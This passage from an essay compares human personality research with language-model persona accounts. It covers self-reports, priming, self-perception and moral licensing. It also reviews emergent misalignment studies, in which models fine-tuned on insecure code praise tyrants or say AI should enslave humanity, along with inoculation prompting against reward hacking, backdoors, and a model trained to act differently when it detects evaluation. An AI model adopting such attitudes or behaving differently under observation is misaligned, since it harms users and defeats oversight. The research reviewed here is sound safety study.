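The scoring alone could produce much of this pattern. The behaviour score measures how well a model followed the policy it was asked about, so the same stereotyped answers count as failure under a policy of avoiding bias and as success under a policy of going with one's first intuition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model always gets 0.8 out of 1 for stereotyping. It then scores 0.2 for following the first policy and 0.8 for following the second. If it rates its intention to follow them at 5 and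 2 out of 5, self-report and behaviour correlate at -1, although its stereotyping never changed. The researchers report that the relation also survived a check based on the contrast between the policies, so the scoring may not explain all of it. Either way, the models reported that they intended to be fair but kept stereotyping, so an auditor who relied on their self-reports would be misled.

The evidence for a common cause is stronger for honesty, where the correlation stayed positive. Kocielnik and colleagues call this evidence provisional, because the two honesty policies aren't true opposites and the researchers couldn't run the same check. Most of the remaining agreement also came from a few models. With all four tasks pooled, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and LLaMA 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. A large Qwen model had looked promising in the first study,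 but here Qwen3-235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to -0.14.

The researchers then tested whether a definite character would help by giving each model 30 descriptions of people to play, varied in background, occupation and personality. This made self-reports more consistent across conversations in three quarters of the cases. But it didn't restore the link between self-reports and behaviour in any of the nine models that lacked it, and for honesty it weakened the correlation from 0.53 to 0.38.

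### Asking changes what people do too

Asking people what they intend to do also changes how they behave, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. In one study, asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14% to 26%. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests and found an average effect of d = 0.24. If the behaviour follows a bell curve, the average person who has been asked does it more than about 59% of people who haven't.

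The effect was larger for acts that were easy or socially desirable. Wood and colleagues also tested the leading explanations and found little support for any of them. These were that questions bring an attitude to mind, make people uncomfortable about being inconsistent, or lead them to imagine doing the act, which makes it feel more likely.

The sycophancy reversals are far larger than the average effect of d = 0.24 in people. But this comparison somewhat understates the effect on people, who usually act days or months after answering, when much of it may have worn off. The models made their choices with the questions and their own answers still in the conversation. In a new conversation, a model has no trace of the earlier questions, whereas a person always has some memory of them. Human studies of intention therefore fall between the two conditions that Kocielnik and colleagues used,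 and neither condition is exactly comparable to the studies behind the human correlation of 0.47.

Developers can also use priming deliberately. Yang and colleagues had models write down their personality traits before each decision, along with which traits the situation involved and how to act in keeping with them. This narrowed the gap between self-report and behaviour in 12 of 13 models. The exercise may be a good way to make an assistant play a character more faithfully, but it doesn't show how the model would behave without it. An audit that put its questions and tasks in one conversation could therefore badly underestimate sycophancy in ordinary use.

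### How much depends on the situation?

If behaviour changes this much when a questionnaire is removed from the conversation, models may have little stable character. Several papers from 2026 are relevant, but some study how people vary and others study models playing people. Only a few study the character a model shows when it has not been assigned a role.

Fleeson had already found more variation within a typical person than between people. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in 5,001 Reddit posts, three each from 1,667 users. Two separate methods extracted features from each post, and GPT-4o used these features to fill in questionnaires as if it had written the post. Between 72 and 74% of the variation in the scores was within users. This is at best an upper limit on the influence of the situation, because it includes measurement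 error. That error was probably large, since the two methods' scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.06 on average.

Models that play people vary too little. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, examined simulated populations, in which a model acts out thousands of written profiles so that researchers can try out a survey or a public message. Someone with a fixed profile behaved almost the same in every situation, far more so than real people do. In a simplified form of their framework, the behaviour of person p in context c is

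$$Y_{p,c} = \tau_p + s_c + I_{p,c} + \varepsilon_{p,c}$$

where τ is the person's stable level, s is what the situation does to everyone, I is how this person in particular responds to it, and ε is noise. The term I corresponds to the if-then signatures of Mischel and Shoda. Harry and Feng prove, under two assumptions, that a simulation with fixed profiles can't reproduce the part of behaviour that is specific to a person beyond what is typical of their group. The model receives only the profile and the situation, so it has nothing from which to work out how one person would differ from another with the same profile. They built an alternative that first selects an identity for the situation, such as parent or employee. It came closer to the real amount of variation, but it didn't capture individual people's responses either.

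A simulated character can still show its traits more in some settings than in others. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) gave models the same personality prompts in four kinds of conversation. Differences between high and low scorers on a trait were clearest in small talk and in a cooperative task about saving artworks from a fire. They were smaller in a dispute over a refund and in a conversation to comfort someone who was upset. This pattern resembles how strong situations hide differences between people. The paper suggests reading the variation as adaptation rather than inconsistency.

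None of this shows how steady the Assistant is when it speaks as itself. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PTCBench*. They first gave models a Big Five questionnaire with no personality assigned, and got nearly the same profile on each of five trials. They then told the models to imagine being in a place, such as a bar or a workplace, or having just been through a life event, such as losing a job or getting divorced. On average, imagined places shifted the models' scores much less than the human shifts used for comparison, though some individual traits shifted a lot. These scores are again self-descriptions, which, as we have seen, are a poor guide to behaviour.

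*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) measured how models' choices changed when short, irrelevant stories, such as one about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, came before questions such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Unpleasant stories made Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, over 30% less likely to make the right choice, even when it was obvious. Pleasant and neutral stories also made the right choice less likely, so much of the effect seems to come from adding irrelevant text rather than from the mood of the text. The effects on GPT-4.1, a much larger model, were weaker and often not significant.

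A model's behaviour can also be too consistent. Harry and colleagues told three models about six types of user, some confident and some in distress, and asked for advice on behalf of each. The replies were nearly the same for every type of user. Nobody has yet sampled a model's default behaviour across the situations that arise in ordinary use, as Fleeson did with people.

### What counts as an individual?

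In psychology, a correlation between a trait and an act usually describes differences between people. In studies of language models, it is much less clear what corresponds to a person.

Most of the correlations reported by Kocielnik and colleagues come from a single model under 54 conditions. This is a bit like giving one woman a personality test on 54 mornings and checking whether she takes more risks on the days when she rates herself slightly more adventurous. She might be far more adventurous than her neighbours, but the small changes in her answers could easily be noise. A model with a perfectly consistent character would give the same answers and behave the same way every time, so there would be no variation to correlate.

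Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one model rates its agreeableness at about 4.5 out of 5 and gives way to users 80% of the time, while another rates its own at about 3 and gives way 20% of the time. If the small fluctuations within each model are random, self-ratings and behavior are uncorrelated within each, but the questionnaire scores still show which model is more sycophantic.

Correlations within a model ignore differences between models, which can be large. When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, these differences accounted for 83% of the variation in one honesty measure, 54% in the card game, 48% in stereotyping and 29% in sycophancy. Kocielnik and colleagues also report that models whose self-reports differ tend to differ in behaviour, and they think self-reports can help people choose between models.

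Treating each model as one individual gives a small sample, and with 11 models a correlation has to reach about 0.60 to be statistically significant. The models also aren't independent, since several come from the same developers and most have learned from overlapping text. This is another reason for caution in generalising the results to other models.

It isn't even clear that a model is one individual. Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on its own and inside AutoGen, a program that ran the same network as an agent. When they described various places to the model on its own, its conscientiousness score, which has a maximum of 60, typically fell by about 2 points. Inside AutoGen, the score fell by nearly 20 points for several of the places.

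Persona accounts hold that traits belong to the character. If so, the right sample is a set of characters played by one network, and the 30 character descriptions that Kocielnik and colleagues used come closest to this. The characters described themselves in distinct and fairly stable ways, but their behaviour mostly did not match these self-descriptions.

### What this means for persona accounts

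These results are evidence most directly against inferring a model's character from a questionnaire, but also against assuming that a model told to be a certain sort of person will act like one. If a persona account included that assumption, it would predict that an agreeable character defers more, or that a self-controlled one turns over fewer cards. Those predictions were incorrect for most of the models tested. The results also suggest that the Big Five, which psychologists developed to describe differences between people, may be poorly suited to describing the Assistant.

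These studies don't test the central claims of the persona selection model, which concern a character formed by training. Prompting a language model to be agreeable gives the Assistant a part to play but doesn't change the trained network. The persona selection model also doesn't require the Assistant to describe itself accurately, just as we don't rely only on Hamlet's opinion of himself to understand his character. Post-training may have produced a character who gives pleasant answers to personal questions, which would explain why self-descriptions become more agreeable and untroubled afterwards.

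But this defence complicates the training rule, which treats each reply as evidence about one character. Under that rule, rewarding a model for describing itself as fair should also make it somewhat fairer. If developers can change what the Assistant says about itself and leave its conduct nearly untouched, the rule needs to explain which replies affect behaviour and which affect only what the model says. The implicit bias results hint at such a split, but neither study trained any models, so they can't show what caused it.

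In a fairer test, researchers would change a model's character by training, ask the model about that character in one conversation and observe its behaviour in many others, having written down beforehand what they expected. Researchers have done parts of this. Some have trained models to have new habits and asked the models to describe those habits. Others have looked for traits in a network's internal activity, a method that doesn't rely on the Assistant's description of itself.

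## Do people infer their character from their own acts, and do trained models?

Under the training rule, each reply a model learns to give counts as evidence about the Assistant's character. In the 1960s, the psychologist Daryl Bem similarly proposed that people infer their attitudes from their own behavior, an idea that became self-perception theory. For example, a man asked whether he likes brown bread may answer that he must, since he is always eating it.

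In experiments on people, one act can influence the next, but the effect is usually weak and does not always go in the same direction. Psychologists disagree about whether self-inference causes it. Training can change a language model's behavior much more than this. But the best-known such change surprised researchers, and the persona selection model explained it only afterwards.

### Bem's theory and its rival

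Bem's self-perception theory (1972) holds that people come to know their inner states partly by inferring them from their own behaviour and its circumstances. To the extent that inner cues are weak or ambiguous, Bem adds, a person is in the same position as an outside observer, who has only the behaviour and the circumstances to go on. *On the Inconclusiveness of "Crucial" Cognitive Tests of Dissonance Versus Self-Perception Theories* (Greenwald, 1975) quotes both parts of Bem's statement.

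Circumstances matter because they can supply another explanation for an act. When a colleague praises a restaurant, we conclude that she likes it, but we are much less sure if we know the owner pays her. According to Bem, people discount their own acts in the same way when they infer their attitudes.

Bem offered the theory as an alternative to cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's idea that people feel an unpleasant tension when they act against their beliefs and often relieve it by changing the beliefs. In the best-known experiment on dissonance, which Festinger and James Carlsmith published in 1959, students spent an hour on dull tasks such as turning pegs. The experimenter then paid some of them $1, and others $20, to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. The students later rated the tasks from -5 to 5. Those paid $1 gave an average rating of 1.35, while those paid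 $20 gave -0.05, close to the -0.45 from students who had told no lie.

Festinger argued that $1 was too little to justify the lie, so the students eased the tension by deciding that the tasks hadn't been so bad. Bem replied in 1967 that the result could be explained without any tension. In his view, a student who sees himself praising the tasks for almost nothing will conclude that he liked them, just as an onlooker would. When Bem described the experiment to people who had not taken part, their guesses about the students' attitudes followed the same pattern as the students' own ratings.

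Psychologists then looked for an experiment that would decide between the two theories. Greenwald examined two attempts, in which students who favoured student control of the curriculum wrote essays against it. The researchers had some of the students think about their original opinion first. Both teams assumed that this reminder would increase attitude change if dissonance theory were right, by making the conflict plainer, and reduce it if self-perception theory were right, by strengthening the inner cue. One team's results favoured self-perception theory and the other's favoured dissonance theory.

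Greenwald objected that each theory could just as well have predicted the opposite. Thinking about an opinion can commit someone to it, and dissonance theorists had long held that people resist changing beliefs they are committed to. Self-perception theorists could argue that we learn more from an act when it goes against a known opinion. If a priest who has long opposed abortion marches with a placard in favour of it, we may think he is more convinced than the other marchers.

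Greenwald distinguished between failed predictions that count against a theory's central ideas and those that count only against the way the experimenter put them into practice. In the second, weaker kind of failure, the theory's defenders can reasonably say that the procedure didn't create the conditions they had in mind. This distinction applies well beyond these two theories. Greenwald argued that, for effects on beliefs and attitudes, both theories were open only to the weaker kind of failure, so no experiment of this sort could decide between them.

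He allowed that dissonance theory's predictions about the body might be easier to refute, since the theory involves a state of tension. Two years later, in *Dissonance and self-perception* (1977), Fazio, Zanna and Cooper used that tension to separate the theories. They proposed that self-perception applies when people endorse a position they find acceptable, even if it isn't their favourite, and that dissonance applies when they endorse one they would normally reject.

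To test this, Fazio and colleagues gave participants something external to blame for any discomfort. Participants who had freely endorsed a position they rejected then changed their attitudes no more than those who had been given little choice. Dissonance theory predicts this, because they no longer had to attribute the discomfort to their own conduct. Participants who had freely endorsed an acceptable position still changed their attitudes, which suggests that discomfort was not the cause. Unlike the earlier experiments, this one tested a rule for predicting when each process occurs from things researchers can measure beforehand.

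### The foot in the door

The main evidence that self-perception affects behaviour as well as attitudes comes from the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. On Bem's account, doing the small favour makes them see themselves as helpful, and they agree to the larger request because it fits that self-image.

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the original experiments in 1966. *The safe-driving sign study*, a Macmillan Learning blog post, describes them based on a close rereading of the paper. In the first experiment, a caller asked women in Palo Alto, California, to answer a few questions about household soap. Three days later he asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in their homes counting and classifying the products there.

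| First call | Agreed to the visit |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Heard about the organisation, but received no request | 27.8% |
| Received the request, but not the questions | 33.3% |
| Received the request and, if willing, answered the questions | 52.8% |

These figures include the women who refused the small request. They were about a third of those asked, and none of them later agreed to the visit. Including them keeps the comparison fair, because the women who remained would have been an unusually obliging group. But it also understates the effect on the women who did the favour. If the refusers would have turned down the visit anyway, the favour raised agreement among the other two thirds from about 33% to about 79%.

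In the second experiment, researchers went door to door with one of four small requests. They asked residents either to display a three-inch sign or to sign a petition, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, different researchers asked if they could put a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in the front garden. Fewer than 20% of residents who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had been asked to display the small safe-driving sign and 47% of those who had received one of the other three requests.

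The 47% is the more interesting result for a theory of character. Someone who has signed a petition about litter has learned little about her views on road safety, but she may have learned that she is the sort of person who supports good causes. The published figures don't establish this, because they again include people who refused the small requests, and Freedman and Fraser did not report how many had agreed.

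Later studies found smaller effects. The original gap between 22% and 52.8% converts to a correlation of about 0.32. A 1983 review by Beaman and colleagues found that the effect was generally weak, and *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (Dillard and colleagues, 1984) put the correlation at 0.17 even under the best conditions, which is equivalent to raising agreement from about 41% to 59%. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski repeated the original procedure in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and 2013 (*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*). It worked only in Ukraine in 2003. Compliance had also dropped over time, so people may have become warier of such requests.

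Dillard and colleagues also examined when the effect appeared, with mixed results for Bem's theory. The effect depended on whether people received an incentive for the first favour, as we would expect if they discount acts that have an outside cause. But a more demanding first favour should have a larger effect, because it gives people stronger evidence about themselves, and they did not find this. They concluded that the theory had serious flaws.

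### Does the self-concept do the work?

Two studies measured whether the favour changes how people see themselves, and whether that change predicts what they do next. They reached opposite conclusions.

Gorassini and Olson changed how helpful people considered themselves. Self-ratings rose when a small favour earned social approval, and fell when people learned that everyone else was doing the same favour. But these changes did not predict who would agree to the large request. Women already saw themselves as more helpful than men did before the experiment, and only this difference in self-ratings predicted compliance.

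Burger and Caldwell paid some people $1 to sign a petition about homelessness. Those people saw themselves as less altruistic than unpaid signers did, and two days later fewer of them agreed to help with a food drive. The researchers told other participants that they were helpful people. These participants saw themselves as more altruistic than people who weren't told this, and more of them volunteered. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, indicated that the change in self-concept led to the change in behaviour.

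The payment result is good evidence for discounting, because people helped less after the same act when it had an outside cause. The mediation analysis is weaker evidence, because researchers can randomize who receives a dollar but not people's self-concepts. Something else that the dollar changed could therefore have affected both the ratings and the volunteering. Together the studies show that psychologists can easily change how people describe themselves, but researchers still disagree about whether the new description then changes what people do. Similarly, prompts made models describe themselves as agreeable without making them defer more.

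Jerry Burger argued in a 1999 review that self-perception is only one of several processes that affect whether a first request makes people more likely to agree to a second. The first request can also commit people to a cause, make them want to be consistent, suggest to them what others do, or annoy them enough that they refuse the second. Some of these processes increase compliance and others reduce it, so Burger could explain why the first request worked in some experiments and failed in others. To predict the result of a new experiment, one would have to know how strong each process will be in it.

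### Good deeds that license bad ones

Self-perception theory implies that a good deed should lead to more good deeds. Other research found the reverse, which psychologists call moral licensing. Monin and Miller reported in 2001 that after people had a chance to reject openly prejudiced statements, they were more likely to discriminate in an imaginary hiring decision.

*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) reports two meta-analyses of how a first act affects later behavior. One covered good first acts (217 effects from 31,242 people) and the other covered bad ones (132 effects from 14,443 people). Participants did, remembered or imagined the first act.

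They report the results as g, the standardised difference. A positive g means that the second act went against the first, as when people behave worse after a good deed or better after a bad one. A negative g means that the second act matched the first, so the -0.44 in the table is an increase in helping.

| First act | What people could do next | Reliable result | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Something bad | More bad behaviour (licensing) | 0.25 |
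| Agreeing to a small prosocial request | Agree to a larger one | More helping (consistency) | -0.44 |
| Bad | Something good | More good behaviour (compensation) | 0.27 |
| Bad | Something bad | None | |

A g of 0.25 is about as large as the average effect of asking people what they intend to do, and it may be an overestimate. A large multi-laboratory replication of Monin and Miller's work found an effect of 0.15, down from 0.87. Kuper and Bott reanalysed two meta-analyses of licensing and concluded that, after correction for unpublished failures, the true average might be close to zero. Those meta-analyses also included only studies whose authors expected licensing, which left out most of the evidence for consistency.

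The same procedure can produce different results. Sachdeva and colleagues had people write about their own moral traits, such as being fair or generous, and found that they then gave less to charity. Aquino and colleagues used the same task and found that people behaved more generously afterwards. Blanken and colleagues also used it and found no effect.

If a theory allows a good deed to lead to either more good deeds or fewer, it needs a rule for when each will happen, or almost any result will fit it. Psychologists have proposed many such rules. One is that good deeds license bad ones when people see them as progress towards a goal, and encourage more good ones when people see them as a sign of commitment to it. Others depend on whether anyone is watching or how long ago the deed was. Ferguson and colleagues conclude that current theories can't readily explain the pattern in the table.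 The pattern suggests a rule, that the outcome depends partly on what people have the opportunity to do next. But Ferguson and colleagues found the pattern by sorting existing studies, so the rule needs a test on new ones.

The last row of the table is the most important for persona accounts. If people inferred their character from their acts, someone who had just done something bad should conclude that she is that sort of person and do more of it. Across 132 effects, there was no reliable sign of this. In language models, however, bad acts have spread the most dramatically.

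### Training a model on bad acts

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 exchanges in which a user asked for ordinary programming help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. They then asked the trained model open-ended questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight such questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some praised tyrants or said that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the trained model's rate was about 6%.

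The researchers also trained several comparison models. One was trained on secure code and showed no such change. Another was trained on the same insecure code, but the users said they needed it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. That model gave almost no misaligned answers, so the flawed code alone can't have been the cause. A third was trained to comply with harmful requests. The original insecure-code model still refused most such requests, but it was far more likely than the third model to give hostile answers to innocent questions.

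*The persona selection model* applies its training rule to the main result, treating flaws planted for an unsuspecting user as evidence of malice. Marks and colleagues explain another result in the same way. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct for part of the late nineteenth century. This example is clearer than the insecure code because a writer who uses those names probably lived at that time, whereas a writer of flawed code might be malicious, careless or joking.

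The inference in these cases differs from the one Bem described, which helps explain why bad acts spread in models when they don't in people. Marks and colleagues rely on the fact that a person who does one of these things is more likely to do the other. That is a claim about how people differ, and trait psychology broadly supports it, since acts of the same kind correlate across people, though only modestly. Self-perception theory is about what an act does to the person who performs it. Both claims can be true. For example, people who cheat at cards may be more likely to cheat on their taxes, even if getting someone to cheat at cards once makes her more honest about her taxes that year.

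A trained model is in some ways more like Bem's outside observer than like a person who has just done something wrong. A person has years of other evidence about herself, so one bad act in a laboratory adds little. Betley and colleagues trained a model on thousands of bad acts, with almost nothing to offset them except its earlier training. No ethics committee would allow an equivalent experiment on people, so we don't know whether 6,000 acts of sabotage would change a person's character too.

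If the persona selection model is right, a bad act should also have different effects in training and in conversation. In training, the act is evidence about what the Assistant is like, so it should lead to more bad acts. In a conversation, the model continues the text as the character would. People who have done wrong sometimes try to make amends, so a faithful imitation of a person could show compensation there. The training rule by itself covers only the consistency expected after training.

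### A request as an outside cause

The legitimate request in Betley and colleagues' comparison worked much like the dollar in Burger and Caldwell's study. Both gave an outside reason for the act, which greatly reduced how far its effects spread. Developers apply this in inoculation prompting, where they include such a request during training and leave it out afterwards.

Two groups described the method in 2025, in papers both called *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan and colleagues trained a model on replies that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the examples, the trained model wrote in capitals but still in English. The method also greatly reduced emergent misalignment. Later that year, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried it on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning.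 Cheating ordinarily led to wider misbehaviour, but when the instructions presented it as acceptable, the model learned to cheat without misbehaving more widely.

For Marks and colleagues, code with a security hole suggests malice if nobody asked for the hole, and obedience if somebody did. Tan and colleagues suggest a different explanation, which makes no mention of character. Training adjusts the network in order to make the given reply more probable, and the pressure to change depends on how improbable the reply was to begin with. The usual measure of this is the loss on a reply with probability p:

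$$\text{loss} = -\ln p$$

As an invented example, suppose a model would write the insecure code 1% of the time without the instruction and 90% of the time with it. The loss is 4.6 without the instruction and 0.1 with it. With the instruction, the model has little left to learn, so the training changes it less.

These explanations are hard to tell apart, for much the same reason that Greenwald gave about dissonance and self-perception. An instruction that makes bad behaviour more excusable usually makes it more probable too. Tan and colleagues found that even telling the model it was "a malicious, evil assistant" protected it against emergent misalignment. That instruction makes the character worse, so the result may seem to count against an account based on character, but a defender can answer that the model learned only how the Assistant behaves when told to be evil, which implies little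 about how it behaves otherwise.

A better test would compare two instructions that make the bad reply equally probable, only one of which excuses it. The excusing instruction should protect the model better if character matters, but no better if only probability does. In the other paper, Wichers and colleagues found that instructions worked better the more strongly they brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, which favours the probability explanation. Whichever explanation is right, this finding lets a developer rank instructions before training on any of them.

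### Models that describe what they have learned

If a trained model has formed something like a self-concept, we might expect it to describe its new habits. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained some models to make risky economic choices and others to write insecure code, using examples that never described the behaviour. Models trained on the risky choices described themselves as bold or willing to take risks, and a model trained on insecure code said that the code it wrote was insecure. Some models could also tell whether they had a backdoor, a habit that appears only when a particular trigger is in the prompt, though they couldn't normally say what the trigger was.

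These self-descriptions were more accurate than models' answers to the Big Five questionnaires, which predicted little about their behaviour. This is probably partly because the researchers asked about a specific habit, which they had just made very strong. Questions about specific acts also predicted behaviour better in the questionnaire studies.

The result only partly resembles self-perception. Bem's man recalls how much brown bread he has eaten and infers that he likes it. The trained model did not have its training examples in its context when it answered. Training may have made both risky choices and the word "bold" more probable without the model ever reviewing its own conduct. In that case, training caused both the behaviour and the self-description, and neither caused the other.

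Descriptions of an assistant can also shape a model's behaviour. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Hua and colleagues trained a model on documents stating that it adds optional labels called type hints to Python code only when it is being evaluated. The model then added them when it could tell it was being evaluated. Marks and colleagues take both results as support for their account, in which statements about the Assistant are evidence about its character, just as sample replies are.

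The closest human counterpart is the label in Burger and Caldwell's study. People who were told they were helpful volunteered more, and the models likewise behaved as they were described. But habits such as answering in German are easy to adopt and don't require a model to give anything up. We can't tell from either experiment whether a model that reads about its own honesty will tell the truth when a lie would help it finish a task.

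### Does GPT-4o change its mind to fit its essays?

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr and colleagues (2025) repeated the classic essay experiment on GPT-4o. They asked it to write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then to evaluate him. Its evaluation shifted towards the position it had argued in the essay. The shift was much larger when the researchers told the model it could choose which essay to write, although they had set up the choice to get the essay they needed.

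Priming can easily explain the effect of the essay on its own, since the essay was still in the conversation when the model gave its rating. The effect of choice is harder to explain this way, because the model saw an essay on the same side in both conditions. However, an author who chose a side probably believes in it more than one who was told to take it, and a good predictor of text should have learned this.

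Dissonance and self-perception theory both predict the effect of choice, so the experiment isn't evidence for one over the other. Fazio and colleagues distinguished the theories by giving people something else to blame for their discomfort, which assumes that people felt discomfort. For a language model, an inference from choice to belief is enough to explain the result, and we would need separate evidence to conclude that the model is also in a state of tension.

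The experiment also differs from emergent misalignment in how long the change should last. Lehr and colleagues changed only the text given to the model, so a new conversation would start from the original attitude. Betley and colleagues changed the network's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output, so the effects carried over into every later conversation. When a person revises her view of herself after one act, the change again falls somewhere between the two.

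### What did researchers expect?

Before publishing their results on insecure code, Betley and colleagues asked other researchers to rate how surprising they would find each item on a long list of possible findings, which included the real ones. The researchers found the real results highly surprising. The main ideas behind the persona selection model were already in print by then, including the suggestion that training might act as evidence, but they did not lead these researchers to expect the results. Marks and colleagues themselves present emergent misalignment as one of several surprising results that their account explains.

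An explanation after the fact carries less weight here because other results could have been explained about as naturally. If the model had merely become careless in other tasks, we could have said that insecure code is a sign of incompetence. If only its code had changed, we could have said that the examples revealed a habit and not a character.

Some of the other results could more easily have come out the other way. Lehr and colleagues registered their two studies in advance and used a theory about people to predict which way choice would push the ratings. Betley and colleagues also tested whether apparent intentions matter by training a model on the same code with legitimate requests, and that model could easily have turned out just as hostile.

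Once researchers knew about emergent misalignment, they could look for it with other training data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. All three produced broad misalignment, even in a model with half a billion parameters. The direction of the effect was predicted correctly, but one could have predicted it by simple analogy with insecure code, without any theory of character.

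There are still no predictions about which models will change, or by how much. When Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, on the same insecure code, it showed almost no misalignment unless it was asked to answer in a format that resembled code. Both models were trained on the same examples, so what those examples implied about their author can't explain the difference. A persona account could say that the smaller model was worse at inferring character, but the half-billion-parameter model that Turner and colleagues trained was presumably even worse at it, and it still became misaligned.

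## Does a sense of identity change what people do, and does it change what models do?

The psychologist Daphna Oyserman developed the theory of identity-based motivation, which resembles the last step of a persona account. A randomised trial of a school programme based on the theory found modest gains in grades, but these were less certain a year later.

AI developers now train models on written descriptions of the character they want, and this can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Developers usually also train the model on examples of the behaviour described, so it is harder to tell how much of the change comes from the description.

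### Which identity comes to mind?

In *Identity-Based Motivation*, Oyserman and Destin (2010) describe the self-concept as a large collection of identities that people never fully integrate. Some are personal, such as being a good speller, some are social, such as being a boy, and others concern the future, such as becoming a doctor, as a child might hope to do.

The theory makes three claims about these identities. "Dynamic construction" means that the immediate situation determines which identity comes to mind and what that identity seems to imply. "Action readiness" means that people are then readier to do whatever fits that identity. "Interpretation of difficulty" means that people who feel that an act fits their identity take its difficulty as a sign that it is important, while people who feel that it doesn't fit take the difficulty as a sign that it is "not for people like me" and stop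 trying.

Oyserman and Destin give the example of an eighth grader, about 13 years old, who expects to get all As and to be popular. One day she can't follow her maths teacher. If she is thinking of herself as an A student, she may copy down the problems and stay after class to ask about them. If she is thinking of herself as a popular girl, she may be watching who is passing notes to whom and not notice that she doesn't understand the lesson.

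Dynamic construction makes it hard to predict what she will do, because both identities are hers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she stays after class 60% of the time when she has the A student in mind and 10% of the time when she has the popular girl in mind. If q is the probability that the A student comes to mind, the chance that she stays is

$$0.6q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.1 + 0.5q$$

If we know only that q is between 0.2 and 0.8, our forecast could be anywhere from 20% to 50%. To narrow it, we would need to know which identity this classroom brings to mind and what being an A student means to her there. She might see good grades as part of being Mexican American, or as in conflict with it. Asking her more questions about what she is like won't narrow the forecast.

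The theory can explain either outcome afterwards, because we can say she had the A student in mind if she stayed and the popular girl in mind if she left. *Supporting Identity-Based Motivation* (Oyserman, Lai and colleagues, 2025) presents this breadth as an advantage. Some studies find that people act when their future self feels continuous with their present self, and others find that they act when they notice a gap between the two. The paper argues that identity-based motivation can explain both results, while each rival theory can explain only one. But this helps with prediction only if we can also use the theory to work out beforehand which result to expect.

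Experimenters can avoid part of the problem by controlling the context. Horowitz, Sorensen and colleagues (2018), in *Teachers can do it*, describe an experiment in which middle-school boys saw one of several accurate graphs. Boys shown that men earn more than women made more attempts at a maths task than boys shown that women more often finish high school or boys shown graphs that did not mention gender. The researchers attribute this to the earnings graph making success seem like something boys do.

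In another set of studies, students wrote about either a future self they wanted or one they feared. Those who wrote about the wanted self planned to start studying sooner if they were thinking of school as a place where most students succeed, while those who wrote about the feared self did so if they were thinking of it as a place where many fail. This gives a prediction about when identities matter, but to use it outside the laboratory, a teacher would have to know how each student sees school that day.

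The answer scale on a questionnaire can affect how people interpret difficulty. *Process matters* (Oyserman, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2021) describes a study that asked students how often they took difficulty with schoolwork as a sign that the work was important. Some chose from a scale that went up to "31 or more" times a month, and others from one that stopped at "eleven or more". On the longer scale, the same answer looked low compared with other people's. Students who used the longer scale came to believe less strongly that difficulty means importance, and this affected how long they worked on difficult tasks afterwards. Similarly, several language models gave way to users far less often just after answering questions about independent judgment.

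The effects of single cues on schoolwork fade within months. Oyserman's group reports longer-lasting effects from a school programme that repeats such cues over about a dozen sessions.

### The Detroit trial

The group first tried School-to-Jobs as an after-school programme. *A possible selves intervention to enhance school involvement* (Oyserman, Terry and Bybee, 2002) compared 62 participants with 146 other students and reported that the participants had better attendance and more concern about doing well. *Possible Selves and Academic Outcomes* (Oyserman, Bybee and Terry, 2006) reports a stronger test, a randomised trial.

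The trial took place in three Detroit middle schools, where most students came from low-income families. In each homeroom, the researchers randomly assigned about half of the eighth graders to the programme and left the others in their usual elective class. The analysis covered 264 students, 141 of them in the programme. Those in the programme met in groups of about 12, twice a week for seven weeks, with two trained adults from Detroit. They introduced one another by naming skills that would help them get through the year, drew timelines of their futures that included obstacles, and practised breaking problems into steps. The sessions were meant to show students that people like them care about school, and that everyone finds it difficult at times.

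Nearly all the students (97%) already had an academic goal for the coming year before the programme began. The programme focused on connecting those goals to things they could do.

One analysis included everyone the researchers had randomised. The other compared 116 students who had attended at least five sessions with 112 students in the control group who, according to a statistical model, were equally likely to have attended. Most of the students left out of the second analysis were no longer in school, because their schools had suspended or expelled them in the first month. The table shows the programme's estimated effect on average grades, on a scale from 0 to 4. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the programme had no effect.

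| When | All 264 students | 228 "participating" students |
|---|---|---|
| End of eighth grade | 0.23 (p = 0.021) | 0.22 (p = 0.039) |
| End of ninth grade | 0.21 (p = 0.074) | 0.28 (p = 0.031) |

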